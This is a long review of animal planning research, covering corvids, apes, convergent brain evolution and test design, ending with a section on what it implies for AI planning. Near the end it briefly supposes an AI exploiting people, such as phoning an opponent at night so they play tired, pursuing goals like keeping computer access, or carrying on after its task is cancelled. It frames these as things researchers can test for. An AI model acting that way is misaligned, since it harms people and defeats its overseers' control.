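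Finally, two tasks may share some processes without depending on a single general ability. Flaim and Blaisdell describe a theory of human intelligence in which g arises because complex tasks draw on several processes, such as working memory and attention, and share some of them. If two tasks each depended equally on ten independent processes and shared two of them, their correlation would be 0.2. In a rival theory, one limited process acts as a bottleneck for all the others. Either shared processes or a bottleneck could make planning scores correlate across domains, even if each domain had its own planning mechanism.

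### No battery tests planning in two domains

None of these batteries includes a test of planning in any domain. The table lists the closest task in each.

| Animals | Number tested | Closest task to planning |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 56 | Finding the way to a place |
| Pheasants | 31 | Remembering which of ten wells held a worm |
| Pigeons | 22 | Remembering a colour for up to eight seconds |
| Great apes | 43 | Waiting 20 seconds for a larger reward |
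| Chimpanzees | 55 | Remembering where food was while doing a second task |
| Macaques | 6 | Keeping track of objects already chosen |
| Eurasian jays | 10 | Waiting for preferred food |

Waiting tasks are the closest to planning, because the animal gives up something now for something better later. But it only has to hold back, not prepare for a problem that is out of sight. These studies provide some evidence about memory and restraint, which planning requires, but they do not show whether an individual that plans well for food also plans well for anything else. Scores on different learning tasks could correlate strongly even in a species with a separate planning system for each domain, and weakly even in a species with one system for everything.

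The raven experiments cannot show whether skill at one task predicts skill at another. Only three birds took both the tool test and the token test, and they so rarely chose wrongly with the token that their scores on that test barely differed.

To answer the question, a test battery would need planning tasks in at least two domains, along with tests of learning, memory, inhibition and motivation. Suppose planning for food and planning for warmth correlated at 0.3, and each correlated at 0.5 with speed of learning. Among animals that learned equally fast, the correlation between the two planning scores would be only (0.3 − 0.5²) / (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.07. Differences in learning speed would then explain nearly all of the apparent link. If the correlation stayed close to 0.3 after researchers controlled for all the other tests, a shared planning ability would be a much better explanation.

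Such a study would also need many more animals than planning experiments have used. To have an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.185, researchers would need to test about 230 animals. If they raised the reliability of both tests from 0.5 to 0.8, the same true correlation would produce an observed correlation of about 0.3, and roughly 90 animals would be enough.

A single pass-or-fail trial is a very noisy measure of an animal's ability. Researchers usually make a test more reliable by repeating it, but they cannot do that if only first trials count. They could instead give each animal several different problems in each domain, use each problem once, and add up the results.

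## What the similarity of corvids and apes shows

Great apes and corvids have done best in planning tests, but their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago and was also the ancestor of lizards, pigeons and mice. If ravens and chimpanzees can both plan flexibly and that ancestor could not, the ability evolved separately in their two lineages, an example of convergent evolution.

### Emery and Clayton's tool kit

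The best-known argument for convergence is Emery and Clayton's *The Mentality of Crows* (2004), which proposed that corvids and apes share a "tool kit" of four abilities: causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection (thinking about future events). Both have to find perishable food scattered in space and time, and keep track of relationships in large social groups. Emery and Clayton argued that these shared problems led corvids and apes to evolve similar minds, even though their brains are very different.

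Their evidence for causal reasoning included Betty, a New Caledonian crow that bent a wire into a hook and used it to get a small bucket of food out of a tube. For flexibility, they cited scrub-jays that had hidden crickets and peanuts, learned only afterwards that crickets went bad sooner than expected, and switched to looking for the peanuts. Corvids also resemble monkeys and apes when they have to learn a long series of choices between two objects. They pick up a general rule, such as staying with an object that brought food and switching after a failure, whereas pigeons seem to learn each pair from scratch.

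Emery and Clayton's 2004 argument was about intelligence in general, and prospection was the part with the weakest evidence. That evidence came mainly from jays that moved their food after another bird had watched them hide it. Only jays that had stolen food before did this. They acknowledged that a bird might store food because it was hungry at the time, not because it expected to be hungry later. The breakfast experiment and the tests with saved tools came later, and the simulation of a stressed bird has since offered an explanation of the moved caches that does not require foresight.

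It is also uncertain whether the four abilities are connected. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* criticises theories in which a single pressure, such as social life, produces a cluster of skills. If each skill evolves under its own pressures, corvids and apes may resemble each other in several unconnected ways, and a crow's skill with wire would give us no reason to expect that it can plan.

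### Ravens and apes on the same tests

In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Pika, Sima and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens 15 tasks that other researchers had designed for apes and children. The birds had to keep track of food under cups that an experimenter moved, choose the larger of two amounts, tell from a rattle which cup was full and use a person's pointing as a clue. They did the tasks at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age, although one bird stopped taking part in the second round.

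The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks involving quantities and cues to what a person was looking at or trying to do. They did slightly worse on causality and communication, and clearly worse on spatial tasks. The evidence that the gap between ravens and apes varied by type of skill was borderline (p = 0.059), and with so few ravens, a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

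The poor spatial scores are odd for a bird that hides food and finds it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food. Pika also told Scientific American that tasks designed for primates may not suit an animal that flies and has a beak instead of hands. Tracking cups as a person shuffles them may have little in common with remembering where food is hidden.

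None of the 15 tasks tested planning, and a good score on the battery is a poor guide to whether an animal can plan. Long-tailed macaques had earlier scored much like great apes on most of the same tasks, but they failed when they had to save a tool for later. Ravens could likewise match apes on the whole battery without being able to plan.

Researchers have also compared corvids and apes on inhibition, which planning requires. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues put food in the middle of a transparent tube with open ends. The bird had to go round to an opening instead of pecking at the food through the wall. The table compares their results with scores from an earlier study of 36 species.

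| Species | Correct on the detour task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 96% | 66.6 |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341.3 |
| Coyote | 95% | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Western scrub-jay | 77% | 2.9 |

Corvids seem to restrain their impulses as well as apes do, with far smaller brains. But coyotes do just as well, and *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports that cats do too. Capuchins scored 96% on this kind of test but mostly failed to save tokens for later, so this kind of inhibition may be necessary for planning but is not sufficient.

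Parrots did badly in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues, 2017), where 38 birds of four species averaged only 45% correct. When the researchers counted only touches aimed at the food as errors, not exploratory ones, the average rose to 57%, and the score of the best species, the great green macaw, rose from 59% to 77%. The birds tested from the two lowest-scoring species were all about a year old, and their inhibition may not have matured. The parrots also improved over the ten trials, so the task partly measured how fast they learned.

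### What the two forebrains share

In mammals, reaching around a transparent barrier depends on the prefrontal cortex, part of the layered sheet that covers the brain. Birds lack this sheet, and their nearest counterpart to the prefrontal cortex is the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), an area towards the back of the forebrain.

Activity in the two regions can be very similar. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which crows reported whether they had seen a very faint image. Neurons in the NCL fired in two bursts, the first related to the image and the second to whether the crow perceived it. Neurons in the primate cortex behave similarly. Veit and colleagues note that crows and primates may have inherited this pattern from a common ancestor or evolved it separately.

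*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that may be necessary for complex cognition in birds and that evolved convergently: an area like the prefrontal cortex, many neurons in the regions that combine information, a rich supply of the chemical messenger dopamine to those regions, and patterns of activity that support working memory. The layout of the tissue still differs from that of mammals. According to *Conscious birds*, only the areas of the bird forebrain that process the senses have layers and columns like those of the cortex.

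Pika and colleagues note that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. This narrows the gap between ravens and chimpanzees, but a chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times as large as a raven's. If neuron numbers in primates rise in proportion to brain size, a raven has roughly a thirteenth as many neurons as a chimpanzee. Neuron numbers also don't explain the detour scores well, because parrots' brains are as large and as densely packed with neurons as those of crows.

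Two papers published in Science in February 2025 looked at where these similarities come from. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. In all three, sensory information passes through three kinds of neuron in the upper forebrain: one receives it, one integrates it and one sends the result elsewhere. The researchers marked newly formed neurons at three stages of chick development to see the order in which these circuits form. In one of the chick's two main circuits, the receiving neurons form first, whereas in mice other neurons form before them. The neurons of this circuit also come from a different region of the embryo's brain than those of the mouse cortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and came to do the same job.

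The other paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), compared types of cell. It found that birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other neurons. Excitatory neurons, which stimulate others, are also similar across these groups in the hippocampus, but have diverged in the rest of the upper forebrain.

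Marco Grillo, who worked on the first study, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The comparison also works for what the animals inherited. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, but both made them from a forelimb that they had inherited from a common ancestor. The history of the abilities and structures that might support planning is similarly mixed:

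| Feature shared by birds and mammals | Likely history |
|---|---|
| Basic associative learning | Inherited |
| Most types of inhibitory neuron | Inherited |
| Excitatory neurons of the hippocampus | Inherited |
| Sensory circuits in the upper forebrain | Separate origins |
| NCL and prefrontal cortex | Probably separate origins |
| Flexible planning | Separate origins, if both groups have it |

Rats and food-storing birds both have place cells in the hippocampus. If ravens and apes plan by mentally running through sequences of places, as rats seem to do before setting off for a goal, they may be using a mechanism that both inherited from a common ancestor. The circuits that use these sequences to choose an action would then have evolved separately.

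Neither study examined ravens or apes, and the first looked at sensory circuits rather than planning circuits. Its conclusion also assumes that related circuits keep the same developmental origin, but evolution might change how an embryo builds a circuit without changing what the circuit does. Geckos complicate the comparison, because one of their circuits forms in the same order as a mouse's and another in the same order as a chick's. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes a long-standing, unresolved debate over which parts of the forebrain correspond across vertebrates.

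### From similar scores to similar mechanisms

Even a perfect match in behaviour would not show that two species think alike. Seed, Clayton and colleagues, in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, give the example of starlings and locusts, which both prefer a food source they first met when hungry. Hungry starlings learned to peck a blue key that brought food after 15 seconds, and when partly fed they learned to peck a red key that brought it after 10 seconds. They later preferred the blue key, although the timing of their pecks showed that they remembered both delays correctly. The birds seem to have valued the blue key more because they had needed the food more when they learned to use it.

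Locusts learned to link one smell with grass when they were hungry and another when they were full. They later preferred the smell they had learned when hungry, but apparently for a different reason: hunger changes the receptors that detect smells, so the insect perceives the smell more strongly. An experimenter who recorded only the final choices would have found the same preference in both species.

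Ravens and apes might reach the same score in a planning test in different ways. A raven could hide a stone because it values the stone, and an ape could keep a tool because it expects to use it. Bastos and Taylor recommend comparing the errors and limits of species that perform equally well. Experimenters could lengthen the delay, add steps or offer more tools until the animals began to fail. If ravens failed mainly as the delay grew and apes mainly as steps were added, they would probably be using different mechanisms. If both failed at the same points and made the same mistakes, they would be more likely to share a kind of mechanism.

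There is a little evidence of this sort for inhibition. Kabadayi found that raven chicks master detour tasks in a pattern similar to human and rhesus monkey infants, though much faster. Nobody has traced the development of planning in ravens and apes in the same way.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Corvids and apes might also be alike because neither has changed much from their common ancestor. Macphail based his null hypothesis of the 1980s on the view that all vertebrates learn by the same general mechanisms, chiefly association. Under this hypothesis, researchers should assume that species do not differ in intelligence until they have ruled out every "contextual variable", such as hunger, poor eyesight or a body unsuited to the task.

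If Macphail was right, ravens and chimpanzees pass planning tests by using a form of learning that their common ancestor already had, so there is no convergence to explain. Lind's simulation shows how this could work. A single learning rule, with nothing in it specific to clever animals, reproduced the main results of both the ravens and the apes.

Bastos and Taylor reply that contextual variables should distort comparisons more when two species are distantly related, because distant relatives differ more in their senses and habits. Scores should then diverge with evolutionary distance, but on some tasks the opposite happens. Great apes, corvids and parrots can all work out where food is after an experimenter has moved it inside a closed container. Ring doves, which are more closely related to crows than apes are, cannot, and nor can the four lemur species tested. The lemurs can follow food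 that moves in full view, so they are evidently willing and able to take part.

This is good evidence that species differ in more than their circumstances, but weaker evidence about planning, for which there is much less data. Macaques failed to save tools and apes succeeded, which is consistent with a real difference, but small changes to a task can have large effects. Bastos and Taylor themselves describe how apes got food past a trap in a tube far more successfully when they could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away.

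Pigeons could provide a more direct test. Experimenters could give them the same training as the ravens, with a token that a pigeon can easily carry, and then offer them the same choice. If learned value explains the ravens' choices, pigeons should choose the token too. If well-trained and hungry pigeons repeatedly ignored it, ravens would seem to have something that pigeons lack, though it might be a better memory rather than foresight.

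### Two successes do not give a rate

Researchers tested apes because they are our closest relatives, and corvids because of their already established reputation for cleverness. Success in both groups is therefore weak evidence of how often planning evolves. Suppose only two of a hundred lineages of birds and mammals can plan. If researchers start with the two that seem cleverest, and those reputations are deserved, both will pass. Both would also pass if fifty lineages could plan. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to test lineages they had not chosen for their intelligence.

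Publication bias makes the problem worse. Bastos and Taylor warn that negative results often go unpublished because they are hard to interpret.

Testing more crows or more apes does not add independent cases either. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans may all have inherited planning from one ancestor, and so may ravens and New Caledonian crows. Present evidence therefore supports at most two separate origins. A pass in the table means only that the animals behaved as they would if they were planning, since most of these results have other possible explanations.

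| Lineage | Passes | Failures | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Bonobos and orangutans saved tools for up to 14 hours; wild chimpanzees left earlier for distant figs | Chimpanzees did badly in two of three bartering studies | Controlled tests with goals other than food |
| Corvids | Ravens saved stones and tokens; three of four New Caledonian crows mostly chose the right tool; scrub-jays stocked the room without breakfast | Eurasian and Canada jays did not prepare for missing food in related tests | Goals other than food; most of the roughly 120 species |
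| Monkeys | Wild vervets sometimes took the shortest route, possibly by chance or learning | Long-tailed macaques did not save tools; Tonkean macaques and capuchins mostly failed with tokens | Most species |
| Elephants | None clear | Only one of twelve regularly covered both ends of a forked tube, after 205 trials | Saving an object for later |
| Parrots | None | None | No tool or token test by 2017 |
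| Cuttlefish | Ate fewer crabs by day when shrimp reliably came at night | None | Saving an object; ruling out a learned routine |

Parrots are the most useful group to test next. Bastos and Taylor describe experiments in which kea, a New Zealand parrot, had to guess which of two hidden samples was more likely to contain a rewarding token. The kea took account of a barrier inside a jar and of whether the person drawing the sample preferred rewarding tokens. Combining physical and social information is a sign of general reasoning, so parrots may well be able to plan. If they passed planning tests, researchers would still have to work out whether parrots and corvids evolved the ability separately or inherited it from a common ancestor.

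### Causes that come in a bundle

Similar pressures may have shaped corvids and apes, but it is hard to say which ones mattered. Candidates include patchy food, complicated social lives, extractive foraging (getting at food that is hidden or encased) and a long period of development. In 2014, Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs drew attention to bodily freedom, the range of movements an animal's body allows. Hands, or a beak and feet that can work together, give an animal more actions to choose from.

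If corvids and apes share all five possible causes, any one of them or any combination could be responsible, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possibilities. Researchers cannot distinguish between these by comparing only two groups. They need species that have some of the five and lack others.

Orangutans spend much of their time alone, yet they saved tools as bonobos did, so living in a close-knit group may not be essential to planning. Long development also looks doubtful as a shared cause, because the ravens in Pika and colleagues' study did as well at four months as at sixteen, an age when an ape is still an infant.

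Comparing closely related species can make it easier to separate causes, because they differ in fewer ways. Chimpanzees hunt, which often means waiting for an uncertain reward, while bonobos eat more of the plants that grow around them. Seed and colleagues report that chimpanzees waited longer than bonobos for a larger reward and were more willing to gamble. This fits the idea that foraging shapes patience, but any other difference between the two species could explain the result equally well. A convincing test would need many such pairs, with researchers predicting beforehand which species in each pair should plan better.

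### What convergence would establish

If ravens and apes pass the stricter tests, choosing correctly on first trials in several domains and losing interest in a tool once its apparatus is gone, then general planning evolved at least twice. That would show that it requires neither a layered prefrontal cortex nor a brain the size of an ape's, and that it can arise in animals with very different bodies. It would also count against any theory that ties planning to something only primates have.

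Similar planning in corvids and apes would not show that planning is common, or that evolution tends towards it. The ancestors of every living lizard, pigeon and mouse had the same hundreds of millions of years in which to evolve it. The similarity also would not show that the two groups evolved planning in the same way. Planning might have begun with food storing in corvids and with tool use or travel between fruit trees in apes, and become more general in each. Corvids and apes could then score equally on tasks with stones and tokens but still differ on tasks involving warmth or safety.

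The raven and ape lineages also started with many of the same features, including a hippocampus and the ability to learn from rewards. If general planning evolved separately in each, that would be evidence about what evolution can do with a vertebrate brain. Cuttlefish brains are organised very differently, and the last common ancestor of cuttlefish and vertebrates is far older than that of ravens and apes. If cuttlefish could prepare for a problem they had never met, general planning would not require a vertebrate brain.

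## What the animal evidence implies for planning by AI systems

Writers on AI have used evidence from animals to argue about whether a system that learns to plan in some tasks will also plan well in others. They disagree about which animals make a fair comparison and about whether engineered systems resemble animals at all.

### Bees, beavers and people

In *General intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contrasts bees and beavers, which build hives and dams by instinct, with humans, who can look at a hive and a dam and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, yet they learn far more kinds of skill. Yudkowsky infers that the differences between the two brains together give humans a central ability to learn new domains.

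To reach a conclusion about AI, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that tasks which look different share much of the same mental work. A ship's captain and a smith, for example, both break a long job into stages and correct their movements as they go. If most tasks overlap like this, an AI system that masters one domain is already close to mastering others. Yudkowsky compares hoping for an AI that knows only how to do good things to asking for a system that can drive blue cars but not red ones. He accepts that some tasks overlap much less, since programs beat the best human players at Go without being able to do anything else. The argument therefore depends on how much two particular tasks share, which the contrast between bees and humans does not measure.

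One reply is that humans owe much of their range of abilities to language and culture, which let them build on the work of many generations. No engineer invents dam-building alone, so comparing a beaver with an engineer means comparing one animal's brain with the knowledge of a whole society. But language and culture explain only part of the difference, because chimpanzees raised in human homes do not acquire an engineer's skills.

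The contrast also leaves out the animals in between. Even bees learn which colours bring sugar, and some crows choose the right tool for a problem that is out of sight, though their range is much narrower than a human's. If generality comes in degrees, an AI system might carry its planning over to a few similar tasks and no further. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that generality comes in degrees. It compares the chess computer Deep Blue, which could play only chess, with a variant of the algorithm behind the Go program AlphaGo, which also excelled at chess and Atari games. But developers used that general learning method to train a separate, specialised player for each game. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is similar in that it applies to many problems without being a planner.

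The supplement proposes judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. For example, Alice, new in town, memorises the way to each shop, while Beth studies a map. The map takes more effort at first, but it lets Beth drive to places she has never been and find a way around traffic. Similarly, an AI system that had only memorised solutions would do as well as one with the equivalent of a map until the problem changed.

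### One general system or many services

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two routes to capable AI. On the task-based route, developers train systems separately for each job, as engineers had to design each use of electricity. On the generalisation-based route, a system learns from some tasks and then handles new ones with little further training. Humans are Ngo's main example of the second route, since we can do mathematics even though our ancestors did not evolve by doing it. He thought this route more likely for jobs such as running a company, which offer too few examples to learn from directly.

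One species is enough to show that the second route is possible, but not that AI training will follow it. Language models have since provided more evidence, because they do many jobs that nobody trained them for separately. But their training text includes a great deal about running companies, so when a model gives a chief executive good advice, it is hard to tell which route produced the ability.

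In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler rejects the comparison with animals. An animal has to feed itself, escape predators and breed with a single brain, so it needs general life skills. Drexler points out that an engineered system needs only the skills for its task. Developers can train it on the pooled experience of many systems, copy what one system has learned into another, and run it only when they need it. He argues that a collection of limited services, including services that develop new ones, could do everything people might want from a single general agent. Such a collection could plan for any problem even if each service could plan for only one.

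In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) doubts that work divides so neatly. To write his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how one service for understanding ideas and another for writing essays would share that impression. He also argues that people reuse the same faculties for most tasks, so it would be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system. He argues only against modules whose roles people have to specify, which he claims will lose out to structures that a system learns for itself.

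The point about shared faculties is weaker than it seems, because several AI services could share a memory or a model of the world and still plan separately, just as an animal's separate planning mechanisms could draw on one working memory.

Developments since 2019 partly support each side. Companies now sell single models that translate, write code and answer medical questions, which is closer to what Ngo expected. But they also adapt these models to particular roles through instructions and extra training, and combine them with other software. Because a general model can supply narrow services, we cannot infer from how much a model can do how people will organise the systems they build from it.

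### Training tasks in place of an ecology

Biologists use an animal's ecology to infer which mechanisms it may have inherited. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its training, although training corresponds to both evolution and individual learning.

A system with a narrow training can plan and still be a specialist. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put simulated foragers in a world with two patches of apples. After n steps in a patch, the reward for staying one more step was

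r(n) = 30e^(−0.01n)

The marginal value theorem in ecology states that a forager should leave when a patch's current yield falls to the average rate for the whole trip, including travel. With the reward used in one simulation, the best stay is about 57 steps if the patches are 20 steps apart and about 78 if they are 40 apart. One artificial forager, which learned to predict the results of its actions and trained on imagined sequences of 15 steps, came to leave patches much as the theorem predicts. Artificial foragers that learned only from the rewards they received behaved less like real animals.

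The successful forager trained on four maps, which differed only in the distance between the patches. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it could plan an escape or store apples for later. The forager resembles Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey, which looked ahead but could plan only escapes.

Language models are at the other extreme, because their training text covers far more kinds of problem than any species has faced. In the earlier worked example, a general planner gave a species a net benefit only if the species met enough novel problems. By the same reasoning, the variety in the training text should favour general mechanisms more strongly than a jay's ecology does. But it also makes generality harder to demonstrate, because it is difficult to name a domain as foreign to a language model as a tool task is to a raven.

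### Planning problems without familiar names

Researchers have tried to create unfamiliar planning problems by renaming everything in familiar ones. They write a problem in a formal language that lists the objects, the possible actions, the starting position and the goal, then replace every name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string. This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the structure of the problem, but a language model that relied on associations between familiar words should fail.

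PlanBench, a set of tests that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, included problems that involved stacking at most five blocks and could be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Early language models could not solve even these reliably, and they failed almost completely when the problems used random names. Several studies concluded that language models could not plan.

That conclusion is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Some involved hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt at each problem and could not use other software, and a program checked every plan.

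| System | Solved with original names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems without the names. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains anyway, from their structure. For example, it worked out that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid was the game Sokoban. But it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never identified. If its success had depended on recognising the domains, it should have lost many more in the second group.

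Renaming is still a weaker test than giving a raven a tool, because all eight types of problem were already public, even though the problems themselves were new. The description also lists every action and its effects, which an animal would have to discover.

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however inefficient, so simple routines could solve many of the problems. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift carrying passengers between floors. A lift can carry people one at a time in four actions each, so 430 passengers would take 1,720 actions. A plan of that length may need no more foresight than a short one. In the stacking problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro often relied on a heuristic, putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from scratch. The vervets that went to the nearest banana also relied on a heuristic.

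Routines are unlikely to explain all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at planning. It solved 25 of the 45 problems in which robots paint a floor, where a robot can trap itself behind tiles it has already painted. That was more than any conventional planner solved. But it did worse than the conventional planners in Sokoban, where one wrong push can leave a box permanently stuck.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, also tests whether a system can discover how a problem works. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but leading models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard version, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Small changes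 to a task can evidently affect models as much as apes.

Such a rapid rise is strong evidence that models can now work out unfamiliar rules and act on them. It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond games like these, because developers knew about the test and could prepare for it.

### Does training on mathematics and code carry over?

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If training in those domains also improved planning in others, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism.

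The increase from 20 problems solved with GPT-4.1 to 205 with GPT-5 may be an example. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning probably caused it. But the two models differ in other ways, and that training may have included planning puzzles.

Other evidence points to narrower gains. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems whose setup had not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning, but there were too few earlier results to rule one out. Epoch AI also cautions that the acceleration on the other three measures may not extend to work that is harder to check.

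Developers could test this more directly than biologists can. They could train one copy of a model further on mathematics and another for just as long on something unrelated, such as translation, and then give both a range of unfamiliar planning problems. This would be a cleaner version of cross-fostering because the copies would start out identical. If the mathematics copy did better, researchers would still have to check whether it had become better at planning or had only learned to work longer before answering. Limiting both copies to the same amount of written reasoning would help distinguish between these explanations.

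### One overall score, uneven abilities

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but this raises the same difficulty as the general factor in animals. Newer models usually have more computing power and better training data, which can improve many separate skills at once. If this general progress accounts for 80% of the variance in each of two test scores, and the remaining variance is unrelated between the tests, the scores will correlate at 0.8 across all models but not at all among models at the same stage of progress.

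One AI model can score higher than another overall but lower on a particular skill. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

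The differences can be larger in real work. Epoch AI gave models tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects, and graded them as it would a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65%. It also pointed out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Astra averaged 17 points less than Fable, although the two were roughly level on the index. None of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

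METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. By November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The models did worse at tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

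In OpenAI's figures, agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) did not always do better at work that is easy to check than at work that needs judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, even though a computer can check code more easily than most kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents also improved at longer tasks between March and October. Their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the rates also depend on what people trusted the agents to do.

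None of this shows that models have a separate planner for each kind of work. A model might plan an evaluation competently and still choose a question that nobody needs answered, or fail at a coding task because it does not know the company's software. Performance on long tasks does not clearly measure planning either, since 27 hours of work may consist of many short steps that the model can check as it goes. To isolate planning, researchers would have to give models the same knowledge in every domain and vary only how far ahead they need to plan.

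Success by models from several companies adds less evidence than success by independently developed models would. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek developed the three strongest model families in Corrêa and colleagues' study, but these companies train on much of the same public text, read the same research and use similar methods. Their models are more like closely related species than like ravens and apes. The leading model from each company matched or beat every conventional planner at serving sandwiches and collecting spanners, but all three fell well behind in directing planetary rovers. A shared origin could explain this pattern, although repetitive problems may simply be easier for these models. Running many agents built on one model does not provide independent cases either.

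### General planning and broad goals

A raven that plans with both stones and bottle caps is still planning to get food, so a planner can be general without having many goals or lasting ones. This is clearer in conventional planning programs. Scorpion Maidu can take on any problem written in its formal language, which makes it more general than any raven, but the user supplies the goal, and the program stops once it has a plan or runs out of time.

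Drexler makes a similar point about learning. He argues that a system can acquire human-like skills through curiosity and imitation without acquiring anything like a person's life goals. He suspects that people expect the two to go together because they do in animals, where the individual that learns is also the one that has to survive. He thinks such systems can still do harm while pursuing a limited task, through flexible action in the physical world or skill at holding people's attention.

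A general planner can act in many different ways even when its goal is narrow. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo could consider only legal moves in Go. A general system with the same goal might learn that tired people play badly, and so telephone its opponent in the middle of the night. Its goal would be as narrow as a raven's, but its plan would draw on knowledge of people, sleep and telephones. Premack's observation that each animal skill serves a single goal therefore offers little reassurance about AI, because the range of means a system will consider matters as well as the number of its goals.

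Ngo expects people to give AI systems broader goals for commercial reasons. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive. Its owners may then join several narrow systems into one and tell it to maximise shareholder value, a goal with no natural end. The service directing the others would need broad knowledge and have to run long enough to complete complex plans. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. They differ on whether a set of limited services could direct the others equally well.

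In an earlier report with the same main title, from September 2026, OpenAI states that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. This is evidence about how one company uses its models, not about what the models would pursue if nobody gave them a task.

To find out, researchers could give a system many unrelated tasks and check whether it pursues the same further outcome in all of them, such as keeping access to a computer, even when that does not help with the task. They could also check whether it pursues that outcome again in a later session without a reminder. A single instance would be weak evidence, because the system might have copied a pattern from its training.

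Another test would be to cancel a task halfway through, much as an experimenter might destroy the apparatus in front of a raven. A system planning only to complete the assignment should stop. One that carried on might have a goal of its own, or it might have learned a strong habit in training of finishing what it starts. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by blocking the usual steps and leaving open an unfamiliar way to reach the same result. The system could take that route if it had a goal, but not if it was only repeating habitual steps.
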